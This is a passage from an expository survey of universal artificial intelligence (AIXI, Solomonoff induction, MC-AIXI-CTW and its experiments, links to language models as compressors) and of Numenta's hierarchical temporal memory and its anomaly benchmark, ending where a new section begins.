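Solomonoff's method, which dates from the 1960s, starts with every program for a universal computer, which is one that can run any program. It discards the programs that contradict what has happened so far and gives each of the others a weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Short programs therefore count for much more than long ones, though even long ones count a little.

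Suppose an agent faces a box with two buttons. It has only pressed the left one, which gives a reward of 1 every time, and only two programs reproduce this history. The first program is 3 bits long and gives no reward for the right button, while the second is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 4 for it. (Real programs would be longer, and there would be infinitely many of them.) The programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, which we divide by their total, 5/32, to get probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

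If the agent has one press left, the left button is worth 1 and the right button is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it presses left. With two presses left, it does better to try the right button first, because it can use what it learns. There is a 0.8 chance that it gets nothing and returns to the left button for 1, and a 0.2 chance that it gets 4 twice. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, compared with 2 for pressing left twice. AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to gain it more reward than it gives up by exploring, so it needs no separate rule for curiosity.

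### The equation

AIXI applies this calculation to all programs and all possible futures. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ. Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, k is the current cycle, and m is the final cycle.

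The equation is easiest to read from the right. U is the universal computer, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly these observations and rewards, including those already received. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. The other Σ signs average over everything the environment might return, and each "max" picks the best action at that point. The sums and maxes alternate because the agent sees each response before it acts again. Finally, "arg max" returns the best action rather than its value.

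AIXI has no built-in rules of logic, whereas OpenCog and NARS both depend on handwritten ones. Hutter thought that AIXI would learn to reason logically if doing so earned it rewards, but he listed this as something that would be interesting to show. He thought much the same about association and creativity, and conceded that most of his claims about such abilities still needed work.

### What Hutter could prove

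The strongest results are about prediction, where the guesses don't affect what happens next. The predictor's error at each step is 1 minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, the squared errors add up to at most ½ × ln 2 × K, or about 0.35K, however long the sequence is. For a 1,000-bit program, the limit is about 347. Each time the predictor gives the right symbol a probability below one half, the squared error is more than 0.25, so this can happen at most about 1,386 times. Hutter considered it fair to say that the problem of sequence prediction was solved, apart from the computing time.

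Hutter found that no comparable guarantee is possible for an agent that acts. In one example, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", with a reward of 0 forever. The agent cannot know in advance which action leads where, so any agent will fail in one of the two possible worlds. In another example, only one of many actions is correct. If the action is a 20-bit code for a lock, even the best agent may need more than a million attempts, whereas a predictor watching somebody else enter the code would soon learn it.

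Hutter therefore settled for weaker results. AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, but not necessarily of those it doesn't take. It is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. His 2003 paper only claims the stronger statement, that no program could learn significantly faster: "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal".

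In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a measure of intelligence, which they described informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure takes the total reward an agent can expect in each computable environment, scaled to between 0 and 1, and averages these values using weights that favour simple environments:

intelligence of an agent = Σ (weight of environment × agent's expected reward in it)

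*From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition, since it maximises the same weighted average that the measure calculates. This score is therefore no evidence that the measure captures what people mean by intelligence.

### The cost of a version that runs

No computer can run AIXI. To add up the weights, it would have to determine which programs reproduce the past, and some programs run forever without producing the next symbol. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs. A computer can keep improving its estimate of the weights, but it can't determine how close the estimate is to the true values.

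Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle. It works as follows:

1. Before it starts, it goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps the programs that provably never overstate how much reward they can expect.
2. In each cycle, it runs all these programs. Each one proposes an action and states a reward that it can expect.
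3. It takes the action with the highest stated reward.

Each cycle takes time proportional to t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about the length of a 12-letter word, there are roughly 10^30 programs to run. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 operations per second would need about 40,000 years to run one step of each program. The search for proofs takes far longer, because the proofs are usually much longer than the programs.

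With this much computation, AIXItl is at least as good as any program within the length and time limits, judged by the expected reward that can be proved for each program. This restriction is significant because, as Hutter acknowledged, a program might choose well but take an unreasonably long time to justify its choices. For example, nobody knows how to prove useful statements about the expected rewards of today's large neural networks.

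Hutter deliberately left computing time out of the theory to separate how much experience an agent needs from how much calculation it needs. He considered this separation one of his main insights. He gives the example of RSA encryption, which is secure only because factoring a very large number takes too long. AIXI could read an RSA message almost at once, because the program that cracks the code is short and its running time doesn't matter in the theory.

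### The choice of universal computer

In 2003 Hutter described AIXI as free of parameters and thought it depended only slightly on the choice of universal computer. But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, much as the length of a text depends on its language. This does little harm to prediction, because translating programs from one computer to another takes a fixed number of extra bits, which raises the limit on errors by a fixed amount.

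*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that agents have no such protection. For any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button, one can choose a universal computer that gives very high weight to one world. This world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives it reward again once it does anything else. AIXI will then stick to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from it. It never discovers that it is actually in an ordinary world, because the two look identical until it deviates from the policy.

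In one example, the agent's task is to predict a sequence of bits. AIXI follows the policy even though it gets only every third bit right, which is worse than flipping a coin. Leike and Hutter also showed that, for some choices of universal computer, an agent that does nothing earns almost the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure.

Pareto optimality is even less informative, because every policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival does better than a given policy in one environment, the two must choose differently at some point, and another environment will reward the policy's choice there and punish the rival's. AIXI is therefore Pareto optimal, but so is an agent that always presses the left button. Leike and Hutter concluded that "no nontrivial and non-subjective optimality results for AIXI remain".

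Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such a computer is unnatural, but there is no accepted definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily universal computers can simulate each other, but the calculation has no stable answer. One could instead require that programs translate easily to and from some ordinary reference computer, but someone would still have to choose the reference, and the requirement may not exclude the bad cases. If AIXI follows the policy whenever it expects a reward above 0.001, the bad computer needs only about 10 extra bits to run the ordinary computer's programs.

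### Too little exploration

Even with an ordinary universal computer, AIXI may never discover the best course of action. Suppose that in the two-button example the agent assigns a probability of 1% to the program in which the right button gives a reward of 4, and that it always looks 20 presses ahead. Pressing left 20 times yields 20. Trying the right button first yields 19.61 on average (0.99 × 19 + 0.01 × 80), so the agent presses left. It learns nothing about the right button by doing so, and therefore makes the same choice every time. If the right button does give 4, the agent misses three quarters of the available reward forever.

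Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI has this problem in general. In some computable environments, it never approaches the best possible performance. The agent is making the right choice given what it knows, and most unlikely ideas aren't worth testing. But this means that AIXI's performance depends on its starting weights, which are supposed to matter less as it gains experience.

Tor Lattimore's variant BayesExp adds exploration and does approach the best performance on average, whichever universal computer it uses. Leike and Hutter weren't satisfied with this either, because BayesExp has to try actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The standard it meets is also odd, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap it can't escape, where it then does as well as any agent could.

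### An agent outside its world

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can alter or destroy the player's mind. A real machine is part of the world, which can damage it or switch it off. Hutter had noticed one consequence in 2003. A robot that starts with no knowledge may work perfectly until its battery runs out, and by then it is too late to learn about recharging. He concluded that such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive.

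AIXI also can't correctly represent a world that contains itself or another AIXI, because it considers only environments that a program can describe, and no program can do what AIXI does.

Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct solution, in which the agent treats its own actions as part of the sequence it is trying to predict. They proved that this can fail even in a world that returns each action as the next reward. But in the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the agent might never choose such a sequence itself. They also proved that, after a technical correction to the probabilities, the agent learns any world without randomness. It is still unknown whether the agent would behave well in practice.

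They think more highly of an older solution from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. It uses a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which can themselves consult the device. When a definite answer would cause a contradiction, it answers at random. An agent with such an oracle can represent worlds that contain agents like itself. Computers can approximate some reflective oracles ever more closely, a stronger result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself. The agent still needs unlimited computing power.

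AIXI works out its best action for every future cycle. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt, Hutter and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids most of this planning. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains that Self-AIXI predicts what it will probably do later and uses this prediction to choose its next action. This is closer to how people plan. Someone accepting a job has a rough idea of how they will behave in it, but doesn't decide in advance what to do on every working day.

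Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI would eventually perform as well as AIXI, but *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) objects that their proof relies on unjustified assumptions. To fix this, it has the agent occasionally act at random, and proves that this version performs nearly as well as possible in the long run. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and two colleagues combine Self-AIXI with reflective oracles.

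In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues go further by having the agent predict a whole universe that includes itself. This mainly changes how it treats similar agents. Suppose two identical copies play a game in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Under standard game theory, each copy should defect, because defecting earns more points whatever the other does. But an agent that expects its copy to make the same choice compares 3 points for cooperating with 1 for defecting, so it cooperates.

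Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues defend it, and prove that such agents can predict each other consistently if the possibilities they consider include the true universe. They also construct a version that meets this condition while considering every computable universe. They suggest the theory may help explain today's AI agents, whose underlying models also predict actions and observations together. Like the other variants, their ideal agent can't be run in full.

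### A definition of the goal

Hutter and Legg mainly claimed to have defined the goal, not to have found a way to reach it. In 2003 Hutter called AIXI a suggestion for a mathematical definition of AI and admitted that it wasn't a practical solution. He argued that such a definition was needed because unlimited computing power wouldn't make every problem easy. It would make perfect chess trivial, since the rules define exactly what counts as winning, but nobody had defined driving a car or surviving in nature so precisely. The Legg-Hutter measure is also a definition, since it specifies how to score an agent but not how to build one.

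Hutter sometimes claimed more. He wrote in 2003 that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". In 2012 he called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, though he added that it was "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm". By then he also hoped that approximations such as MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that learned simple games, would be useful in practice.

The computational questions may be most of the problem. Hutter granted that a practical system would probably need many special-purpose methods from the start, which is close to Ben Goertzel's view. He also worried that human intelligence might depend on information that evolution had accumulated through an enormous amount of computation. In that case, he wrote, it would be impossible to derive an efficient program from a simple definition of AI.

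## Experiments with computable approximations of AIXI

Hutter developed MC-AIXI-CTW with Joel Veness, Kee Siong Ng, William Uther and David Silver. It learns to play a game without being given the rules. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) calls it the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI.

The program replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a sum over much simpler models called prediction suffix trees, and samples possible futures instead of checking them all. Earlier attempts were more limited. Hutter mentions a brute-force version for repeated games in which each player has two choices, and another that sampled programs at random.

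The word "approximation" is used loosely here. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that no program can converge on AIXI's choices, even with unlimited time, though one can for a version that accepts slightly less than the best possible reward. More computing time helps MC-AIXI-CTW make better use of its suffix trees but doesn't turn it into AIXI.

### Predicting with suffix trees

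A prediction suffix tree predicts the next bit from the last few bits, which are its context. It gets its probabilities by counting. If a zeros and b ones have followed a context so far, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

(b + ½) / (a + b + 1).

This gives ½ when there is no data and 1/6 after two zeros.

Suppose the program sees a 1 followed by 0101 and considers only the two trees that look back at most one bit. One tree ignores the previous bit, and the other keeps separate counts for bits that follow a 0 and bits that follow a 1. The table shows the probability each tree gives to each bit of 0101 before seeing that bit.

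| Bit | Previous bit | Tree without context | Tree with one bit of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/4 |
| All four (product) | | 0.0234 | 0.1406 |

The trees start with equal weights, so the mixture gives the sequence a probability of ½ × 0.0234 + ½ × 0.1406 = 0.0820. The tree with context contributes 0.0703 of this, so its weight rises to 86%. The mixture now gives a probability of 0.79 that the next bit is 0. If the pattern continues for four more bits, the weight of the tree with context rises to 98.6%.

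As in AIXI, simpler models start with more weight. Each tree gets an initial weight of 2^(−n), where n is the number of bits needed to describe its shape. The description uses one bit for each branching point and one for each branch that stops before the maximum depth. In the example, both trees need one bit, so they start with equal weight.

The number of trees grows extremely fast. There are 26 with a depth of at most three and 458,330 with a depth of at most five, and the experiments used depths of 32 to 96. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from the 1990s, avoids going through them one at a time. It stores counts at every point of one large tree and combines them from the bottom up:

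weighted probability = ½ × (probability from this point's own counts) + ½ × (weighted probability of the 0-branch × that of the 1-branch).

At each of the deepest nodes, the program uses only that node's own counts. The result at the root is the exact sum over all the trees. Each new bit affects only one path through the large tree, so at a depth of 96 the program updates just 97 nodes.

Veness and colleagues adapted the algorithm for an agent. They put the agent's actions into the context but didn't have the program predict them. They also gave each bit of the observation and reward its own tree, so their version of Pacman needed 24 trees.

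### Planning by simulation

The program also needs a shortcut for planning. In tic-tac-toe, it has nine possible actions and 19,683 possible observations, so looking nine moves ahead would mean checking more than 10^47 sequences of actions and observations.

Monte Carlo tree search, which had already worked well in computer Go, tries a sample of these sequences. In each simulation, the program picks an action, draws a response at random from its own predictions, and repeats this for a fixed number of moves. It then updates the average reward of the actions it tried. It builds a tree of the futures it has sampled and picks actions at random beyond the edge of this tree.

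Within the tree, it picks the action with the highest value of

average reward + C × √(ln T / n).

Here the average reward is scaled to between 0 and 1, T is the number of simulations that have reached this point, n is the number that tried this action, and C controls how much the program explores. If C is 1, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 100 tries gets a value of about 0.82, and one that has averaged 0.5 over 10 tries gets about 1.19, so the program tries the second action next. It keeps returning to rarely tried actions but spends most of its simulations on promising ones.

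The program updates its predictions inside each simulated future, so an action can score well because of the information it would bring. In principle, this lets it explore as AIXI does. But it looked only 2 to 12 moves ahead, which is often too few for new information to increase its reward, so Veness and colleagues had it take many random actions while it learned. In tic-tac-toe, about 60% of its actions were still random after 500,000 moves.

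The researchers measured the agent's performance separately, over 5,000 cycles without random exploration. The scores therefore leave out the reward lost while learning, although AIXI is meant to maximise reward over its whole lifetime.

### Results on eight small games

The agent reached optimal or nearly optimal play in all eight smaller test problems. The table shows how much experience and computing time this took on a workstation with two quad-core processors. The last column gives the score when a simpler planner replaced the tree search. This planner used the same number of simulations but chose every action after the first at random.

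| Problem | Cycles of experience | Search time per action | Reward per cycle | With the simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor of four cells | 5,000 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
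| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, there is gold behind one door and a tiger behind another. The agent gains 10 points for finding the gold and loses 100 for finding the tiger. It can also listen, which loses 1 point and reveals the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 points on average. If the agent listens twice and hears the same thing, the result is correct 97% of the time, and opening the door gains about 6.7 points on average. In Extended Tiger, the agent also has to stand up before it can open a door, but listening is only useful while it is sitting. The simpler planner failed at this longer plan and scored about as badly as an agent that listens forever.

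The rock-paper-scissors opponent plays at random, except that it always repeats rock after winning with it. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This earns an average of 0.25 per round. The agent matched that score, which is impressive because it was given neither the rules nor the opponent's habit.

Kuhn poker is a two-player game with a deck of three cards. The opponent played a game-theoretically optimal strategy, against which the agent could earn an average of at most 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per round. The agent achieved this, but needed five million rounds. Some of the delay is due to chance, since such a small average gain is hard to detect when players win or lose whole chips every round.

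The tic-tac-toe opponent moved at random, and a win was worth 2 points. A score of 0.60 per move equals a win about every 3.3 moves, close to the minimum of three. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010), a shorter paper on an earlier version, reports that the agent's main difficulty was learning not to make illegal moves. A player may only move to an empty square, but suffix trees cannot conveniently express that rule for all nine squares at once, so the agent had to learn it from many separate positions.

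Veness and colleagues compared MC-AIXI-CTW with two other general learning programs. U-Tree groups its past experiences into a small number of situations and learns how valuable each one is. Active-LZ makes predictions with a method related to the Lempel-Ziv compression used in zip files. MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well as both wherever the researchers could compare them. In rock-paper-scissors, the earlier version of MC-AIXI-CTW reached optimal play within a million cycles, while Active-LZ fell short even after 100 million. U-Tree did well on most problems but ran so slowly that the researchers limited it to 50,000 cycles per problem.

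The comparison seems reasonably fair. The researchers had to write their own version of U-Tree because none was public, but they tuned it for each problem. They also tuned MC-AIXI-CTW for each problem, choosing how far it looked back and ahead and how much it explored. Hutter later wrote that the same agent adapted to all these environments "without any domain knowledge", which is slightly generous given this tuning.

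The simpler planner did nearly as well in most of the games. Veness and colleagues concluded that planning several steps ahead mattered less in these games than learning an accurate model. The limits of the suffix trees therefore matter more than those of the search.

### Pacman with a memory of four moves

The hardest test was a version of Pacman with about 10^60 possible states. The agent didn't know the layout of the maze. Its 16-bit observation recorded adjacent walls, any ghosts or food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether it had eaten a power pill, which lets Pacman eat ghosts.

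The agent learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, and its scores improved with more experience and more simulations. Nobody knows the best possible score, so it is hard to tell how close the agent came. It sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts in view. It also failed to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, but the paper lists no reward for catching one, which may explain the failure.

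The agent's short memory could explain the trouble in corridors. Each cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits to record (2 for the action, 16 for the observation and 8 for the reward), and the agent used a context of 96 bits, so it remembered fewer than four moves. It also planned only four moves ahead. In a long corridor, all the observations it remembered may look the same.

### Why suffix trees can't handle images or language

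Veness and colleagues acknowledged that it was "unrealistic" to expect their agent to cope with real-world images or sound. They had proved that its predictions become accurate in any world where the rules stay the same and the next event depends on a limited number of recent ones. In theory that covers a great many worlds, but in practice the agent needs a prohibitive amount of experience if the relevant information is far back in its history.

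In a greyscale picture 100 pixels wide, with eight bits per pixel, the pixel directly above the current one is 800 bits back. A suffix tree has to branch on the bits in between before it can use that pixel, and each branch divides the data into smaller groups. Long before the tree reaches that pixel, nearly every context will be one that hasn't occurred before.

Language has the same problem. A context of 96 bits holds only 12 characters of ordinary text. In "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because of "keys", which is out of range. A deeper tree could reach that word, but it would keep separate counts for "the keys to the old cabinet" and "the keys to the old cupboard", so what it learned from one wouldn't help with the other. A neural network can learn similar representations for the two phrases and use what it learns from one to predict the other.

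Veness and colleagues suggested letting the trees branch on any yes-or-no question about the past, rather than only on the most recent bits. That would help if the questions were useful, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. But either a person would have to choose the questions, which is explicit design again, or the program would have to learn them.

### The move to DeepMind

Shane Legg, Hutter's former doctoral student, co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Silver, Veness and Hutter all later worked there. Silver, Veness and Legg contributed to the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play 49 Atari games from screen pixels. Its neural network learned which features of the screen mattered, an ability MC-AIXI-CTW lacked. The program used neither context trees nor tree search.

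Context trees had a role at DeepMind for a while. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and others there used a descendant of context tree weighting to help an agent explore Atari games. The model estimated how familiar each screen was, and the agent earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar ones. To make this work on images, the researchers had the model predict each pixel from neighbouring pixels instead of from the preceding bits in a sequence, where the pixel above would be hundreds of bits back. A year later, DeepMind researchers tried a neural network in place of the context trees.

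Silver also led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 using neural networks and Monte Carlo tree search. The search method had already succeeded in Go programs before Veness and colleagues adapted it for MC-AIXI-CTW, so its use in AlphaGo need not have come from their work.

### Neural networks that imitate universal prediction

Hutter and Veness later returned to universal prediction in *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues, 2024). The team trained neural networks on the output of random computer programs, hoping the networks would learn to predict like Solomonoff's ideal method. The programs used a language with seven instructions, and the team ran each one for up to 1,000 steps and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

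In theory, a network with enough capacity and unlimited data of this kind would converge to Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on the programs were relaxed. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the necessary assumptions unrealistic and say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal. They also couldn't compare the networks with Solomonoff's predictor, because it can't be computed. The networks did beat a rough benchmark based on the length of the programs that produced the data.

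Another of their tests is easier to interpret because it used sequences generated from random suffix trees, for which context tree weighting is the best possible predictor. The largest transformer trained on these sequences matched context tree weighting, and so did the largest LSTM, an older type of network. But the transformers failed on sequences four times longer than those in training, although the LSTMs did better. The formula for context tree weighting works for sequences of any length.

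Training on random programs also slightly improved the transformers' accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Random programs rarely produce anything like human language, and Grau-Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the text used to train language models fits human tasks much better.

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested how well existing language models compress data. A good predictor can always serve as a good compressor, because a symbol it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. In the earlier example, the tree with context would need about 2.8 bits for 0101, and the tree without context about 5.4. Training a language model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

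Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, compressed Wikipedia text to 8.3% of its original size. It also compressed images to 48.0% and speech to 21.0%, although its training data was mostly text. The paper's abstract gives lower figures of 43.4% and 16.4%, respectively. PNG, an image format, compressed the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, an audio format, compressed the speech to 30.3%. A small transformer trained only on Wikipedia made the images larger, so the ability doesn't come from the transformer design alone.

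These figures leave out the size of Chinchilla itself, which is about 140 gigabytes. Each dataset was one gigabyte, so the compressed images are about 140 times the size of the originals if the model is included. Solomonoff's theory counts the length of the program, and by that standard Chinchilla is a terrible explanation of one gigabyte of images. The standard is a little unfair to a model that people can reuse on any amount of data, but it shows that good prediction alone doesn't make a language model a good approximation of Solomonoff's method.

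Researchers still disagree about how closely language models resemble Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, notes that people now regularly use the theory to help explain deep learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt may be a sign that they roughly approximate it. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) studies how well the theory's guarantees hold when a predictor is only approximate, which seems the most useful question because every real predictor is approximate.

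### Failed or absorbed?

MC-AIXI-CTW showed that a program structured like AIXI could learn several different games, which had been in doubt. But it failed as a route to general intelligence because its models couldn't represent anything as complicated as a photograph or a paragraph. In their later work on universal prediction, Hutter and Veness stopped building on context tree weighting and used it as a baseline for neural networks.

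Researchers who worked on AIXI clearly became part of DeepMind, but it is much less clear that DeepMind adopted their ideas. The link between prediction and compression goes back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948, long before AIXI, and people could have trained language models to predict the next word without hearing of Solomonoff. AIXI may have influenced what Legg and others thought was possible, or which problems they chose, but that influence is hard to measure.

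Grau-Moya and colleagues propose mixing the output of random programs into the ordinary training data of large models, which would have an effect that is easier to measure. If models trained on the mixture were better at unfamiliar problems than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data, universal AI would have made a specific contribution to frontier models.

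## Numenta: a theory of the cortex turned into a company

Jeff Hawkins, like Marcus Hutter, thought that a single principle could account for intelligence, but he looked for it in the brain. In *On Intelligence* (2004), written with Sandra Blakeslee, he argued that every region of the cortex runs the same basic algorithm. The regions that handle vision, hearing and touch have a very similar structure, and the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had already proposed that they consist of copies of one small unit, the cortical column. Hawkins added the theory that the shared algorithm memorises sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what will come next.

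If he was right, engineers wouldn't need the separate modules for vision, reasoning and language that Goertzel was trying to combine. They could work out one circuit and build many copies of it. But similar anatomy only suggests similar computation, because small differences in wiring could greatly change what a circuit computes.

Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky, a former chief executive of Palm, and Dileep George, who left in 2010 to co-found Vicarious.

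### Patterns with very few active bits

Numenta's system, hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), represents everything it perceives or predicts as a long string of bits, nearly all of them 0. Numenta calls these strings sparse distributed representations. The idea comes from the cortex, where only a small percentage of neurons are very active at any moment. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (Ahmad and Hawkins, 2015) gives typical sizes of 1,024 to 65,536 bits, with 10 to 40 of them set to 1.

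Two patterns match if they share at least a certain number of on bits. A low threshold lets HTM recognise a pattern despite noise, but unrelated patterns will sometimes match by accident. If each pattern has n bits, w of them on, and the threshold is θ, the chance that two random patterns match is

Σ C(w, b) × C(n − w, w − b) / C(n, w), summed over b from θ to w.

Here C(n, w) is the number of ways to choose w items from n, and b is the number of on bits the two patterns share.

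Take patterns of 1,024 bits with 4 on bits and a threshold of 2. For any given pattern, the number of others that would match it is:

- sharing exactly two on bits: 6 × 519,690 = 3,118,140
- sharing exactly three: 4 × 1,020 = 4,080
- sharing all four: 1

Of the 45,545,029,376 possible patterns, 3,122,221 match, or one in 14,587. A system that compared every input with thousands of stored patterns would often produce false matches. With 20 on bits and a threshold of 10, it can still recognise a pattern when half the on bits are wrong, but the chance of a false match falls below one in 10^13.

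The calculation assumes random patterns, but real inputs aren't random. HTM is supposed to give similar inputs overlapping patterns, and the formula can't test whether HTM finds the right similarities.

Sparse patterns also let HTM store several predictions in one string by switching on every bit that is on in any of them. Ahmad and Hawkins calculate that if a string combines 20 patterns of this larger kind, the chance that it also contains every "on" bit of an unrelated pattern is about 1 in 5.5 billion.

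### How HTM predicts the next input

The first part of HTM, the spatial pooler, turns each input into a sparse pattern. It contains many columns, each connected to some of the input bits. The 2% of columns with the most active inputs switch on and keep the rest off. With 2,048 columns, about 40 are on at a time.

Each column contains several cells, which the sequence memory uses to record what came before. Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins (2015), in *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model*, explain this with two sequences, ABCD and XBCY. To predict what follows C, the network has to remember whether the sequence began with A or X. It works like this:

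1. At first, B is unexpected and switches on every cell in its columns.
2. After some repetition, one group of these cells has connections from the cells for A, and another group has connections from the cells for X.
3. When A appears, the first group becomes "predictive", meaning ready to fire. When B follows, this group fires first and silences the other cells in its columns.
4. These cells prepare one group of cells for C, which in turn predicts D. If the sequence began with X, different cells in the same columns lead to Y.

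If B arrives without any context, all the cells in its columns fire, and the network prepares for both sequences at once.

The network uses a local learning rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire one after the other, as neurons seem to do. Gradient descent instead requires calculating how each weight in a network contributed to the final error, and neuroscientists have found little evidence that the brain does this.

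### The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark

A program that predicts the next reading from a machine can also warn operators when the readings become unusual. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) introduced a benchmark for this task. It has 58 data files with about 365,000 readings from sources such as servers, industrial machines and social media, plus some artificial data. People labelled the anomalies by hand.

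The benchmark rewards early warnings. Each anomaly has a window around it, whose length is 10% of the file's length divided by the number of anomalies in the file. A file with 10,000 readings and two anomalies would have two windows of 500 readings. The first alarm in a window earns up to one point, depending on how early it comes, and alarms outside the windows lose points. In one of Lavin and Ahmad's examples, an early detection and three false alarms give a total score of 0.69. They rescale the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm gets 0 and a perfect one gets 100.

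HTM scored 64.7, compared with 47.1 for an algorithm from Twitter, 35.7 for Skyline, from the online shop Etsy, and 16.8 for random guessing. In temperature readings from an industrial machine, only HTM detected a subtle change that preceded a catastrophic failure.

This was a good result, but it is weak evidence for a theory of the cortex. Numenta designed both the benchmark and the winning detector, and it tuned every detector's alarm threshold on the same data it used for scoring. HTM's predictions were also only the first step of the detector. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics* (2016) describes a second step, which compares the average prediction error over the last 10 readings with the errors over the last 8,000 and raises an alarm only if the recent ones are extremely unusual. According to the paper, this step would work with other prediction methods too. To find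 out how much HTM contributed, researchers would have to replace it with a simpler predictor and keep the second step.

Other detectors later caught up with HTM. Numenta's own scoreboard listed ARTime first with 74.9, compared with about 70 for HTM and 69.9 for CAD OSE. A post on Numenta's forum, *ARTime leading the Numenta anomally benchmark*, praised the company for publishing the result so quickly.

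Wu and Keogh (2020) made a broader criticism in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, arguing that the popular benchmarks, including those from Yahoo and NASA, contain unrealistically many anomalies, wrong labels and problems that are far too easy. They called Numenta's collection "commendably diverse" but reported that a single line of basic code could solve most of its examples, and they found its scoring "exceedingly difficult to interpret".

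The one-line programs had an advantage because a person could choose a different line and different settings for each file, whereas Numenta required one set of parameters for all of them. That may be why detectors scored well below 100 on a benchmark full of easy examples. But if most of the anomalies are that easy to find, a high score is weak evidence that a detector has learned anything complicated.

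### HTM against recurrent networks

Cui and colleagues compared HTM's sequence memory with four other methods, including LSTM, then a leading neural network for sequences. HTM was about as accurate as the best of them. It predicted demand for New York taxis about as well as LSTM and adapted better after the pattern changed. It also did not need to be tuned for each task.

That was a respectable result for a network with such an unusual learning rule. The task also suited HTM, because Cui and colleagues were studying streams of data that change over time, where a program has to learn continuously. They simulated only one region of cortex and left out the feedback from higher regions, so the experiment didn't test the hierarchy in hierarchical temporal memory. Predicting taxi demand also doesn't require building abstract ideas out of simpler ones, an ability the full theory was supposed to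 explain.

### Products, and two changes of direction

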